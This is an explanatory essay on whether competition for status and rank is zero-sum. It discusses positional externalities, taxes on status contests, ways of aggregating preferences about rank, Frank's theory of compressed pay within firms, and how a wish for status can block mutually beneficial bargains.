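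Drissen therefore proposes calling such contests win-lose. One side's gain still causes the other a loss, but the two need not add up to zero. The distinction affects moral conclusions. If positional competition were always zero-sum, utilitarians would have to be indifferent to it. Prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to the gains and losses of worse-off people, would have to oppose every contest that a better-off person wins against a worse-off one. If such contests are only win-lose, a prioritarian who counts the worse-off person's loss double can accept one in which the winner gains 5 and the loser loses 1, since 5 − 2 is positive, and reject one in which the winner gains 5 and the loser loses 10.

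She assumes we can compare Ana's wellbeing with Ben's on a common scale. Game theorists often do without such a scale and let each player's utility have its own arbitrary unit. If the only possible results are that Ana wins or that Ben wins, game theorists can always choose the units so that the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. The contest is zero-sum in this technical sense, and this description helps predict behaviour because the two candidates have no shared interest to bargain over. But we cannot infer from it whether Ana's victory does more good than Ben's would have.

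Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested in 2026 that status contests may not be zero-sum if people differ in "measure", the weight given to each observer's experience. Some theories about simulated worlds and the probability of being a particular observer imply such differences. In an example that Dai says an AI model wrote, one competitor has a measure of 2 and the other a measure of 1, and the winner gains 10 while the loser loses 10. The weighted total is 20 − 10 = +10 if the competitor with more measure wins, and −20 + 10 = −10 if the other does. Dai thought this might give a person a reason to let his wish for status prevail more often. He also gave a more ordinary reason to let it prevail sometimes, when doing so does little harm to the person's other values.

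One reply to Dai imagined Alice wondering whether to steal Bob's pie. Because she finds herself being Alice, she reasons that she probably has more measure than Bob and should take it. Bob could use the same reasoning to take hers, so it cannot settle who ought to have the pie. The same reply doubted that two people in one conversation could differ in measure at all, since anyone who simulated a famous man a thousand times would also have to simulate a thousand people for him to talk to. Another reply denied that there is any cosmic standpoint from which to add up people's utilities, and pointed out that competitors may simply disagree about what raises or lowers their status. That explanation is better because it does not depend on speculative physics, and it is close to Drissen's own.

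### Is status a fixed pie?

Drissen also considers a defence of the zero-sum claim. On this view, the competitors' feelings about the leadership are irrelevant because they are really dividing a fixed amount of status. A party can create more senior posts, and builders can put up more big houses, but if Ana's status grows, somebody else's must shrink by the same amount.

Drissen accepts that competition may be zero-sum when it is for what she calls pure positionality, which is status, power or prestige considered apart from everything else. But to isolate it, we have to ignore everyone except the direct competitors, leave out whatever is good about the post itself, assume that both sides value the place equally, and disregard any effect on what else they can get. She objects that status always comes with something else, such as a job, a house or a car, and that people care about these contests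 because of concrete things like making decisions in parliament or being taken seriously. She thinks the abstraction fails because it doesn't help us understand real cases.

This reply is not fully convincing. The fact that status always comes attached to something doesn't prove that we can't study it separately, since weight always belongs to some object and we can still measure it. Drissen's earlier argument is a better reply. Even if Ana gains exactly as much status as Ben loses, it may be worth more to her than it was to him, so a fixed amount of status would not by itself make the gains and losses in wellbeing cancel.

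There is also evidence that the total esteem within a group is not fixed. Flynn and Xu (2023), in *A rising tide lifts all boats*, predicted that members of successful groups would have higher status on average, whereas early theories of small groups assumed that one member's status could rise only if another's fell. In one study, 160 students in teams of four built the tallest towers they could from spaghetti and marshmallows, learned how their team had done, and rated their teammates' status. In another, full-time employees recalled a successful or unsuccessful team at work and rated its members. In a third, the researchers varied how well groups did in a simulation. The results supported the prediction, and stronger solidarity in successful groups partly explained them. In two of the studies, the researchers also measured how much people liked their teammates, to check that the ratings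 reflected more than liking.

These results are evidence that the total esteem within a team is not fixed, but they do not show that the total across all teams can grow. The tower-building task was competitive, so esteem may have fallen in the losing teams as much as it rose in the winning ones. A general rise in esteem may be enough for someone who wants respect, but it does not help someone who wants to be the most respected, because it leaves the order within the team unchanged. If all four members come to respect each other more, the least respected of them is still fourth.

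### Believing that status is zero-sum

Believing that status is zero-sum seems to affect how people compete for it, whether or not the belief is true. In *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?*, Andrews-Fearon and Davidai (2022) asked why people so often seek rank through dominance, which relies on fear and intimidation, when they could seek it through prestige, which relies on respect and admiration. Across ten studies with 3,372 participants in total, including a preregistered replication, zero-sum beliefs about social hierarchies increased people's preference for dominance but not for prestige. This may be because intimidation seems more useful to someone who thinks she can rise only by bringing somebody else down.

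Psychologists use "zero-sum" loosely here. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) defines these as beliefs that one party's gains inevitably come at other parties' expense, whatever the actual distribution of resources. In Drissen's terms, this is a belief that the situation is win-lose. The belief is correct for a strict ranking with no ties and no newcomers, but it is a mistake to assume the same about esteem within a team or dealings with other people in general.

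Some people do seem to make that assumption. Andrews Fearon, the first author of the ten studies, combined experiments, economic games and surveys of more than 10,000 people in six countries in her doctoral thesis, *Zero-Sum Mindset & Its Discontents*. She found that some people tend to see relationships in general as zero-sum, and that this belief reduces trust and cooperation and encourages dominance and aggression. In a later paper that drew on the thesis, described in Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* (2024), the mindset was also associated with anxious avoidance of competition among people who felt unable or unwilling to fight as hard as they thought success required. In the United States, people's mindset in the year before the Covid pandemic predicted how far they later cooperated with public health measures better than their age did.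 The pandemic cannot have caused a mindset that people already had, but a general distrust of others could have produced both the mindset and the lack of cooperation.

Andrews Fearon also suggests that a zero-sum mindset may be self-fulfilling, according to Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that supported her. If people attack first because they expect others to harm them, a contest over rank does more harm to everyone in it, even though the number of places stays the same.

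### How both sides can lose

Andrews Fearon notes that in a true zero-sum game, the players can neither all gain nor all lose. Contests for rank are often not zero-sum in this sense, because competing uses up resources and can leave every competitor worse off.

Suppose two neighbours have houses of the same size. Each neighbour values having the larger house at +15, having the smaller house at −15, and having houses of equal size at 0. Extending a house costs 10 and, to keep the example simple, gives its owner no extra comfort. The table shows the result for each neighbour.

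| | Second neighbour does not extend | Second neighbour extends |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour does not extend | First: 0; second: 0 | First: −15; second: 5 |
| First neighbour extends | First: 5; second: −15 | First: −10; second: −10 |

Each neighbour does better by extending, whatever the other does. If the other neighbour doesn't extend, extending takes her from 0 to 5, and if the other does, it takes her from −15 to −10. So both extend and end up level, as they began, but each has spent 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player has a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it.

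The gains and losses from rank itself cancel in every box of the table, since one neighbour's +15 always comes with the other's −15. But the contest as a whole is negative-sum, with a total of −10 when one neighbour extends and −20 when both do. The case where both extend is a stronger objection to the zero-sum claim than Ana and Ben's unequal ambitions, because both neighbours lose, and we can see this without comparing one person's wellbeing with the other's.

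Drissen says that positional competition makes Pareto improvements impossible. This is true of the ranks themselves. But in this example, if both neighbours would otherwise extend their houses, an agreement not to do so makes both of them better off.

Hirsch described the same problem using a crowd as an example: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". A spectator gets a better view by rising on tiptoe while the others stand normally, and a worse one by standing normally while the others are on tiptoe. So everyone rises, and they all get roughly the view they had before but are less comfortable.

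In economics, an externality is an effect that a person has on others and does not pay for. Frank calls the harm in this example a positional externality. When one neighbour extends her house, she pays the builder 10 but pays nothing for putting the other neighbour behind. Frank's 2005 paper on the subject is titled *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*.

Competition for rank is more wasteful when people compete by using up time and materials than when they compete by paying more for things that already exist. The neighbours' 10 is a real loss because it uses up timber and labour that could have gone into something else. But if two people bid against each other for an existing plot by the sea, the extra money goes to the seller, who gains what the buyer loses.

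### Overwork and unsafe jobs

In the 1992 law article *Relative Preferences*, McAdams compares spending on rank to an arms race. What a person gains by spending depends entirely on how much others spend, so if rivals match each other, their spending cancels out. Even when someone wins, all of the loser's spending and much of the winner's is wasted. McAdams calls the competition for position itself zero-sum, but argues that it often produces a net loss because it diverts resources from things people value for their own sake.

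He illustrates this with two neighbours who each earn $10 an hour. Each values the leisure lost in the eighth hour of work at $9.50, in the ninth at $10.50, in the tenth at $11.75 and in the eleventh at $13. If they care only about their own income and leisure, each works eight hours, because the ninth would cost more in leisure than it earns. Now suppose each also cares about relative income, so that earning $10 a day more than the other is worth $2, and earning $10 a day less costs $2. An extra hour is then worth $12 to each, and both work ten hours. Their incomes are still equal, so neither gains from being ahead. Each has earned an extra $20 but given up leisure worth $22.25, so each is $2.25 a day worse off than when both worked eight hours.

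People may give up safety for the same reason. McAdams takes this argument from Frank, who applied it to dangerous jobs. A worker can earn more than his peers by accepting greater risks. Others can see what he buys with the extra income, but they often can't see how safe his job is. If all the workers accept the same risks, none of them gets ahead of the others, and they all have more dangerous jobs.

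This explanation applies only if people compete harder over things that others can see. The survey evidence supports that condition better for health and safety than for leisure, since Mageli's respondents were about as likely to want to be ahead in vacation days as in house size.

### Taxing the contest

In the example of the two houses, each neighbour gains 5 by extending, whatever the other does, so any tax above 5 on extensions stops both. With a tax of 6, a neighbour who extends gets −1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't extend, and −16 instead of −15 if the other does. Neither extends or pays the tax, and both stay at 0. With a tax of 4, both would still extend and would also have to pay the tax.

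The case for this tax does not depend on giving any weight to the wish to be ahead. The neighbours are level whether both extend or neither does, so the tax saves 20 without changing their rank.

The neighbours could also agree not to build. But each would then gain by breaking the agreement, and McAdams adds that they may find it hard even to discuss one. People look down on envy and on pleasure in other people's misfortune, so few will admit to their neighbours, or even to themselves, that they want a house to be ahead of others. McAdams thinks society is probably still better off with these norms, because they may also weaken the wish to be ahead.

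A tax can also help when it does not stop people from competing. McAdams cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng on "diamond goods", which people value because they are expensive. If a tax doubles the price of diamonds, a $1,000 gift of diamonds is still worth $1,000 to the person who receives it, although the stone is smaller. The government raises money at almost no cost to the buyers. Few goods are purely positional, but McAdams shows that the argument can still work for those that are partly positional. If 90 per cent of a diamond's value to its owner comes from its price, each dollar of tax costs the buyer only 10 cents of value. If the government gives that dollar to people who spend 70 per cent of it on things they value for their own sake, the tax produces a net gain as long as collecting it costs less than 60 cents.

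Income tax may also do less harm than economists usually suppose. The standard objection is that it discourages work, but in McAdams's example both neighbours already work too much because each is trying to earn more than the other. A 20 per cent tax would bring them back to eight hours, since the ninth hour would then be worth at most $10 to either of them, less than the $10.50 value of the leisure they would give up.

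These remedies are harder to apply outside invented examples. The tax on extensions works because we know exactly what rank is worth to each neighbour and know that the larger house brings no comfort. But a real extension might give a child a bedroom. Taxing one status symbol may also just push people towards another, a problem McAdams notes with laws against luxuries.

For that reason, McAdams thinks governments may do better to require a minimum of the goods that people neglect in the race for status, such as safety at work. A hockey player, for example, might give up his helmet for a slight advantage, but if the league required helmets, all the players would be safer and no worse off in the competition. McAdams argues that such a rule is not paternalistic, because it need only assume that each player would prefer a rule that binds everyone, not that players are wrong about what they want.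 Nobody can say exactly how much safety workers would choose if they did not care about relative income, but McAdams suggests comparing how much they value safety when they bargain collectively with how much they value it when they bargain alone. Part of the difference may come from competition for rank, although unions also differ from individual workers in other ways.

### Rivalry that benefits other people

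Competition for rank can also do good if the rivals produce something useful. Drissen suggests that competition for highly complex jobs, such as surgery, may give patients better care. McAdams accepts that efforts to satisfy incompatible wishes for rank are socially desirable in certain narrow cases.

Suppose two trainee surgeons compete for rank, with the same values for being ahead, behind and level as in the house example. Each can take extra training that, apart from its effect on rank, leaves them 10 worse off. Both take it, and because they stay level, each ends up at −10. But if each surgeon's training gives future patients benefits worth 12, the total is −20 + 24 = +4, so the rivalry does more good than harm overall even though it hurts both surgeons. A tax of 6 on training would deter both surgeons from taking it, which would make them 20 better off in total but their patients 24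 worse off.

Education is harder to judge, because some of what students do to get ahead is useful and some is not. If employers raise the qualifications they demand as more people obtain them, applicants spend more and more on study for the same chance of a job. On Hirsch's account, this is waste. But people may learn things in those extra years that they enjoy knowing, or that make their work more useful to others, and these benefits remain even if nobody moves up in rank. Whether the competition is worthwhile depends on how these benefits compare with what students could have gained by using the time differently.

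Whether competition for rank is zero-sum also depends on what people must do to rise. If a hospital promotes the surgeons who spend the most hours in the building, they may all stay late without treating anyone better. If it promotes those whose patients recover best, surgeons should put more effort into patient care, although some might avoid the sickest patients.

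## What happens when preferences about rank are added together?

To judge whether it is good for one person to overtake another, we have to combine their preferences with everyone else's. We could add up everyone's utility, look for changes that nobody objects to, hold a vote, or let people bargain. Each method has a different problem when people care about rank, and one simple model shows all four.

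Suppose that each person's utility is

*u* = *m* + *as*.

Here *m* is her material welfare, meaning what she gets from income, health and so on, apart from any comparison with other people. Her status score, *s*, is the number of people ranked below her minus the number ranked above, and *a* is the weight she gives to that score. If A ranks first, B second and C third, they score 2, 0 and −2. If all three are level, each scores 0. If A and B share first place, they score 1 each and C scores −2. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) uses this score to study how organisations can get more work out of people who care about their position.

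In a fixed group of people, the scores always total zero. Each pair of people at different ranks adds 1 to the higher person's score and subtracts 1 from the lower person's, while a pair at the same rank changes neither score. Moldovanu and colleagues prove the same result for people sorted into classes. Suppose a group has *n* people, and one of its classes has *p* people below it and *q* people in it or below it. Each of the class's *q* − *p* members has *p* people below and *n* − *q* above, and so scores *p* − (*n* − *q*). The total for the class is therefore (*q*² − *p*²) − *n*(*q* − *p*). Each class's *q* is the *p* of the class above it, so when we add up all the classes, the middle terms cancel and leave *n*² − *n*², which is zero.

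### Adding up utilities

If everyone gives rank the same weight, total utility is the total of material welfare plus *a* times zero, so it doesn't matter who is on top. Each person's wish for rank counts at full weight, but what people gain by ranking above others exactly offsets what others lose by ranking below, however large *a* is. If moving C from the bottom to the top would reduce somebody's material welfare by even one unit, the move lowers the total, although C may want it more than anything else in her life.

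Preferences about distance cancel in a similar way. The gaps between each person's income and the average of other people's add up to zero, so if everyone has the same marginal degree of positionality, *γ*, total utility is (1 − *γ*) times total income. With Alpizar and colleagues' estimate of about 0.45 for *γ*, giving everyone an extra $100 would add only about $55 worth of utility per person.

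However, people do not all care equally about rank. Suppose A's weight on rank is 3, B's is 2 and C's is 1, and that material welfare is the same under every ranking.

| Ranking, highest first | A's utility from rank | B's utility from rank | C's utility from rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| All level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
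| B, C, A | −6 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| C, B, A | −6 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Each pair now adds the higher person's weight to the total and subtracts the lower person's. The total is therefore greatest when people are ranked by how much they care about rank, with those who care most at the top. Someone who doesn't care at all goes to the bottom, where she is no worse off.

This has some appeal, because it gives high places to the people who get most out of them and low places to the people who mind least. But it takes no account of who is best at anything or who has treated others well, and a person can improve her place simply by wanting it more.

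C can also pretend to want a high rank more than she does. If she tells a planner that her weight is 4, the planner will choose the order C, A, B. Her real utility from rank rises from −2 to 2, while the real total falls from 4 to −2. A and B have the same reason to exaggerate, and once everyone does, the planner learns nothing from asking.

The planner could discourage this by charging people for the harm their claims do to others. C's false claim harms A by 6 and B by 4, so she would have to pay 10 for an improvement worth only 4 to her, and she would do better to tell the truth. But people would need something other than rank to pay with, and a rich person may find it easier to pay than a poor person who cares more.

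### When a fall hurts more than a rise pleases

We have assumed so far that a score below zero hurts a person exactly as much as an equal score above zero pleases her. Psychologists and economists have found that people often mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion. The same may be true of rank, since only the lower-paid staff in the University of California experiment seemed to react to news of the salary website.

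Suppose all three people have a weight of 1, but a negative score counts double. Any strict order then gives 2 to the person at the top, 0 to the person in the middle and −4 to the person at the bottom, for a total of −2. The three-way tie still totals 0, which is higher. Partial ties also total −2. For example, if A and B share first place, they get 1 each and C gets −4.

The argument for the tie adds up gains and losses without favouring anyone, including people who are badly off. The tie wins only because a low rank hurts more than a high rank pleases. The argument can fail if some people care about rank much more than others. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, and negative scores counting double, the order A, B, C totals 6 + 0 − 4 = 2, which again beats the tie.

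The result also assumes that people measure gains and losses from a tie with everyone else. They might instead measure them from their current place, in which case loss aversion would favour the existing ranking, even a very unequal one. If the order is A, B, C and all the weights are 1, moving to a tie takes two points from A and gives two points to C. Losses count double, so the total change is −4 + 2 = −2. The salary experiment does not show which comparison people make, because it changed what staff knew about their places without moving anyone up or down.

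Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, suggest that loss aversion may differ between money and status, because later gains can easily make up for lost money, while lost status may be hard to recover. They do not test this idea. If they are right, people will fight harder to keep a rank they already hold than to rise to it.

### The Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem

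Adding utilities requires us to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The Pareto principle avoids such comparisons by counting a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. When people care only about rank, no change meets this condition, because the scores always total zero and anyone's gain requires someone else's loss. The principle therefore gives us no grounds for calling one strict order better than another, or for choosing between a strict order and a tie.

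In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used a weak principle of this kind to derive a rule for adding utilities. He also thought that, apart from economic payoffs, status seemed to be "the most important incentive and motivating force of social behavior". His aggregation theorem, as Weymark (2013) explains in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, rests on three assumptions. First, each person's preferences among risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so she ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. Second, society's preferences obey the same axioms. Third, if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. Harsanyi proved that, under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

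If each person's utility is proportional to their rank score, the theorem rules out a social preference for a tie on the grounds that it is more equal. Suppose a coin toss will decide between the order A, B, C and its reverse. A and C each have an even chance of scoring 2 or −2, and B is certain to score 0. Each person's average score is 0, as in a three-way tie. All three are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the tie, so society must be indifferent too.

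But the theorem does not determine what the weights in the sum should be. A society that gives A the most weight and C the least will prefer the order A, B, C, while one with the reverse weights will prefer C, B, A, and both satisfy all three assumptions. We also cannot find the right weights by watching how people choose between gambles on rank. Someone who cares only about rank makes the same choices whether her *a* is 1 or 3, because multiplying all her utilities by 3 does not change which gamble has the highest average utility.

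Because the scores total zero, we also could not work out the weights behind society's preferences, even if we knew all its preferences between rankings. Adding the same number to every weight changes the weighted total by that number times zero, so the social preferences stay the same. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same social preferences as weights of 13, 12 and 11, or of 1, 0 and −1. In the last set, C's weight is negative, so her wish to rise counts against her rising. Normally we could exclude negative weights by requiring society to prefer any change that somebody prefers and nobody objects to. When people care only about rank, somebody always objects, so this condition never applies.

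Material welfare makes the weights easier to find. If A would give up three units of *m* for one more point of score, and C would give up only one, we can infer weights of 3 and 1 from their choices. But to use those weights in a sum, we must still assume that a unit of material welfare is worth as much to A as it is to C.

Harsanyi believed that such comparisons were possible. In another of his arguments, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and so ranks outcomes by average utility. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the observer would choose the order A, B, C, with an average of 4/3, over the tie, with an average of 0. But the observer must already know that being at the top means more to A than to C. Harsanyi thought we could learn this by identifying with other people, because he believed that the same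 function relates everyone's wellbeing to their social and biological characteristics. According to Weymark, Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the utilities that describe how people choose under risk do not measure welfare in the sense that such comparisons need. If so, a weighted sum of those utilities might not be a sum of welfare.

Harsanyi also wanted to leave antisocial preferences out of the sum, which could remove some wishes for rank before the question of weights arose.

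### Voting on a ranking

Majority voting can fail to settle on a ranking when people care only about their own rank, although it seems to avoid the problem of weights by giving each person one vote however much she cares. Suppose A, B and C care only about their own rank and choose between two rankings at a time. The ranking ABC loses to BCA by two votes to one, because B and C both move up and only A moves down. BCA then loses to CAB, because C and A both move up. CAB loses in turn to ABC, which returns the voters to the first ranking. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described such cases.

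Because no ranking beats all the others, the result may depend on who sets the order of the votes. C can finish first by arranging a vote between the ranking A, B, C and the ranking B, C, A, and then a vote between the winner and C, A, B. A vote can also lower total utility. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, moving from A, B, C to B, C, A means that A loses 12 units of utility while B and C together gain only 6.

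Allowing ties does not help. A three-way tie loses to a ranking in which A and B share first place above C. That ranking loses to one in which A is first and B and C share second place, since A and C both gain. B and C can then outvote A to restore the three-way tie. Three people can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, and for each ranking a majority prefers some other one.

The same thing happens when people vote on how to divide a fixed sum of money. For example, three people could divide £30 so that each receives £10 plus £5 for every point of her status score. The three-way tie then gives each of them £10. A and B would vote to replace this with £15 each for themselves and nothing for C. A and C would then vote for £20 for A and £5 each for B and C, and B and C would vote to return to the equal division. In general, when three or more selfish people vote on dividing a fixed sum, any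 division can be outvoted by one that takes money from someone who has it and shares it among the rest. Rankings behave the same way because status scores also have a fixed total.

Larger groups are no more stable. In a club of 100 members, a proposal to move the top member to the bottom raises everyone else by one place, so it passes by 99 votes to 1. If the members pass 100 such proposals in a row, each member goes from top to bottom once and the original order returns.

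Other voting rules cannot solve this without treating people differently. Each person most wants to be first, then second, then third. Swapping any two people's names therefore leaves the set of preferences unchanged but turns each strict order into a different one. A rule that treats everyone alike and uses only these preferences has no basis for choosing one of the six strict orders over the rest. It can declare a tie or draw lots. To choose an order on any other basis, it would need further information, such as how much each person cares or how each ranking affects material welfare.

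### Trading rank for material welfare

If two people care only about rank, the one in second place can offer the leader nothing that would make up for losing first place. If both also care about material welfare, they may be able to make a deal.

Suppose B ranks above A, although A's weight is 3 and B's is only 1. With two people, the higher-ranked person scores 1 and the other scores −1, so A gets −3 from rank and B gets 1. If they change places, A gets 3, a gain of 6, and B gets −1, a loss of 2. If A also gives B 4 units of material welfare, each of them ends up 2 better off. Any transfer between 2 and 6 would benefit both. The Pareto principle could not settle who should rank higher when people cared only about rank, but here it supports putting the person who cares more about rank on top and compensating the other.

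The deal depends on the difference between their weights. If both weights were 3, A would gain 6 from rising and B would lose 6, so no payment could benefit both. The deal also depends on what decides their rank. When people rank each other by income, someone can lose a high place by paying for it. A person who earns £102 and gives £4 to a colleague who earns £100 ends up behind the colleague.

### Pay within firms

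Robert Frank argues in *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* (1984) that employees already trade rank for pay, even though they never negotiate over it. He concludes that if workers care about relative income and can choose whom they work with, wages within a firm must differ less than the workers' marginal products, the value each adds to the firm's output. The most productive workers accept less than their marginal product in return for high rank, and the least productive receive more than theirs for putting up with low rank. Standard economic theory instead predicts that employers will pay each worker her marginal product.

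In the status-score model, this result can occur with just two workers. One produces 110 a day and gives rank a weight of 3. The other produces 100 and gives rank a weight of 1. If each works only with equals, both have a status score of 0, and their utilities are 110 and 100. Suppose they then join the same firm, which pays them 108 and 102. The first worker loses 2 in pay but gains 3 from rank, so her utility rises to 111. The second gains 2 in pay and loses 1 from rank, so his rises to 101. Both are better off, the firm pays out no more than they produce, and the pay gap shrinks from 10 to 6. In this sense, Frank finds his arrangement better for everyone than paying workers exactly what they produce.

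If both workers had a weight of 1, the first would pay at most 1 to rank above the second, and the second would need at least 1 to rank below the first, so neither would gain by working together. Frank argues that mixed firms exist because people differ in how much they will pay for rank. As Rob Henderson notes in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, half the positions in any firm must be in the bottom half, so workers who enjoy high positions depend on others who are willing to take low ones.

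David Friedman, in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, describes the same process from the employer's side. A less productive worker benefits the firm beyond his own output because he raises the relative position of his colleagues. This makes them happier with their jobs, so the firm can hire them for less. A highly productive worker has the opposite effect on her colleagues, so the firm pays her less than her output is worth.

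#### Frank's evidence

Frank's evidence in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) consists largely of pay scales that look too flat for the standard theory. In 1983–84, the best-paid economist at the University of Michigan earned only a little more than twice as much as the worst-paid, although economists' productivity presumably varied much more than that. Rob Henderson illustrates the puzzle with a worker who produces $500,000 for a firm that pays her $350,000. A rival could hire her for $400,000 and still make $100,000, and other firms should then outbid the rival until her pay reaches $500,000. If this doesn't happen, she may be getting something from her present job that the rivals don't offer, which Frank thinks is high rank among her colleagues.

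The economist David Henderson criticised this evidence in an essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *David Henderson on Robert Frank* (2007). He objected that the University of Michigan is a government body, and so a poor test of how free markets set wages. He added that universities also reward their best academics with lighter teaching and more research money, which a comparison of salaries leaves out. Both objections are strong. A flat pay scale might also reflect the difficulty of measuring what each person contributes, in which case it would not be evidence either way about whether people want rank.

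Cardoso (2007), in *Big fish in small pond or small fish in big pond?*, tested Frank's prediction that workers who rank high in their firm earn less than equally productive people who rank low in another, because workers accept lower wages in exchange for rank. She used records of 1.8 million private-sector workers in Portugal between 1991 and 2000. After allowing for differences between workers, she instead found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a person's rank within the firm went with wages 5 to 6 per cent higher.

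This is weaker evidence against Frank than it seems, because Cardoso measured rank by wages. If an employer gives one worker a rise, she also moves up the firm's wage ranking, so pay and rank will tend to rise together even if she would have accepted less for the sake of her position. A better test would measure rank by productivity and see whether pay rises more slowly than productivity.

Cardoso did find some sign that workers give up salary for the prestige of an occupation. More prestigious occupations paid better everywhere, but the advantage was smaller in firms whose occupations differed more in prestige. The deduction for 10 extra points of prestige on a 100-point scale was about 0.7 per cent of salary in fairly uniform firms and about 1.6 per cent in more varied ones. Cardoso concluded that people will pay for a high position in an unequal group, as long as society at large recognises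 the difference.

Klinedinst (1991), in *Are CEOs paid their marginal product?*, concluded that pay compression may disappear once top managers are included in the comparison. Among the 143 American chief executives he studied, those whose companies had the highest returns on equity received only modestly more in salary and bonus than those whose companies had the lowest, as Frank would predict. But a chief executive earned about 19 times as much as an engineer in 1960 and more than 44 times as much in 1988.

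Frank accepted in 2007 that firms had become more willing to hire away each other's managers and that top pay had risen steeply. David Henderson took this as evidence that managers had cared about absolute income all along. Cardoso attributes another possible explanation to Frank, that people compare their incomes with those of old schoolmates as well as colleagues, and so want high pay more than a high place in the firm. But if Frank's theory explains flat pay by comparison with colleagues and steep pay by comparison with outsiders, it can fit almost any pay scale unless we know beforehand whom people compare themselves with.

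Workers may also want rank in a firm for what it will bring them later. Buntrock (2014) found in American employment records that people whose earnings ranked low within their firm were more likely to leave, and that the earnings of those who left rose more than those of low-ranked people who stayed. Higher rank was also associated with higher future earnings. Buntrock therefore thinks that an apparent taste for rank at work may be an ordinary interest in money. If so, Frank's model would still describe a trade, but workers would be giving up current pay for future pay.

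#### Paying people in titles

Employers can raise an employee's rank with a job title, without changing anyone's wage. Rob Henderson quotes Frank's example of a New York advertising agency that gave 150 of its 1,100 employees the title of vice-president. He also cites a survey in which 70% of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a raise for a better title, although they didn't actually have to give one up.

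New titles cannot raise the total status score. If we ignore other differences in rank at the agency, each of the 150 vice-presidents stands above 950 people and scores 950, while each of the other 950 employees stands below 150 and scores −150. The vice-presidents' scores add up to 142,500 and the other employees' to −142,500, so the total is zero. The agency can raise total utility with new titles only if they go to people who care about them more than the rest do, or if they impress people outside the firm.

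The employer can still profit, because people work to win titles. In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, the employer chooses how many classes to divide employees into and then ranks them by output. The arrangement that produces the most work always puts one person alone in the top class. If outstanding talent is relatively rare, putting everyone else in a single lower class works best. If talent is relatively abundant, many small classes work better, in some cases one for each person. The employees' scores total zero however many classes there are, so their extra effort brings them no more status as a group, but the employer benefits from it.

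#### From wages to taxes

Frank defends progressive taxation by pointing to the flatness of pay in private firms. If employees freely accept pay that takes from the highly ranked and gives to the low-ranked, he argues, a tax that does the same resembles an agreement society as a whole might have made. Friedman replies that employees compare themselves with colleagues, whereas most people who benefit from redistribution are strangers to those who pay for it. Friedman also thinks Frank's premise has implausible implications. If people gain by having others below them, the rich should want to oppress the poor, and most American voters should have opposed a campaign to end poverty.

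The first reply is better. Workers who dislike a firm's terms can leave and join a group of equals, which helps make the exchange voluntary, but people can't easily leave a national income distribution. The second reply depends on whether voters care about order or distance. A programme that raises poor people's incomes without moving them past anyone leaves every status score the same, so a voter who cares only about order has no reason to oppose it. A voter who enjoys the size of his lead does have a reason, but his other values may outweigh it.

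### Refusing a joint gain

Grolleau and colleagues argue that a wish for status can stop people from accepting an arrangement that makes enough money for everyone, even if they can pay each other for changes in rank. Their argument challenges the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 claim that people will bargain their way to every available joint gain if bargaining costs nothing and no law prevents it.

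In their example, A earns 10 and B earns 20. A cares only about her own income, but B also cares about the gap between them. His utility is his own income minus half of A's, which is the earlier formula with a *γ* of one half. They can stay as they are or move to one of three alternatives, and both would earn more in any of the three.

| | A's income | B's income | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
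| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Alternative 1 | 15 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Alternative 2 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Alternative 3 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The third alternative produces the most money, but B would block it because A's extra 20 lowers B's utility by more than his own extra 5 raises it. He would also block the second. He would gain from the first, by Grolleau and colleagues' own figures, because he would be 5 richer and still lead by 10, although they write as if he would lose from all three.

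A can still win B's agreement by sharing her gain with him. Grolleau and colleagues say that she would have to pay him at least 7.5 in the second alternative and 10 in the third. Those figures are the gaps between his utility and 20, which was his original income, but his original utility was only 15. Each unit that A pays also raises B's utility by 1.5, because it makes him richer and her poorer. She therefore needs to pay only about 1.7 in the second alternative and about 3.3 in the third. She would still have far more than the 10 she started with, and B would again have more than her.

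The status-score model shows why such payments are often possible. Suppose two company heads could each gain 10 in material welfare by merging their firms, but only one can run the merged firm. They start level and both give rank a weight of 12. The one who gets the job gains 10 + 12 = 22, and the other gets 10 − 12 = −2. The gain and loss from rank cancel, so the merger still produces a joint gain of 20. A payment of 12 from the winner to the loser would leave each with a gain of 10.

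Yet Grolleau and colleagues cite a report that some profitable alliances between companies collapsed because the two chief executives could not decide who would have the top job. Loss aversion is one possible explanation. If each executive gave rank a weight of 25 and a fall in rank counted double, the winner would gain 10 + 25 = 35 and the loser would get 10 − 50 = −40. Together they would be 5 worse off, so no payment between them could make both accept. The executives may instead have disagreed about the price, or each may have held out hoping the other would give way.

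A payment may also fail to make up for lost rank. Grolleau and colleagues point out that a high-ranked person may not feel that money from someone below him restores his position, especially if he wants to keep his distance from that person. If the loss of status lasts, one payment may not be enough. They suggest that a gift might work better than cash because he could take it as a mark of respect, though in some societies he would see a gift from an inferior as no more than his due.

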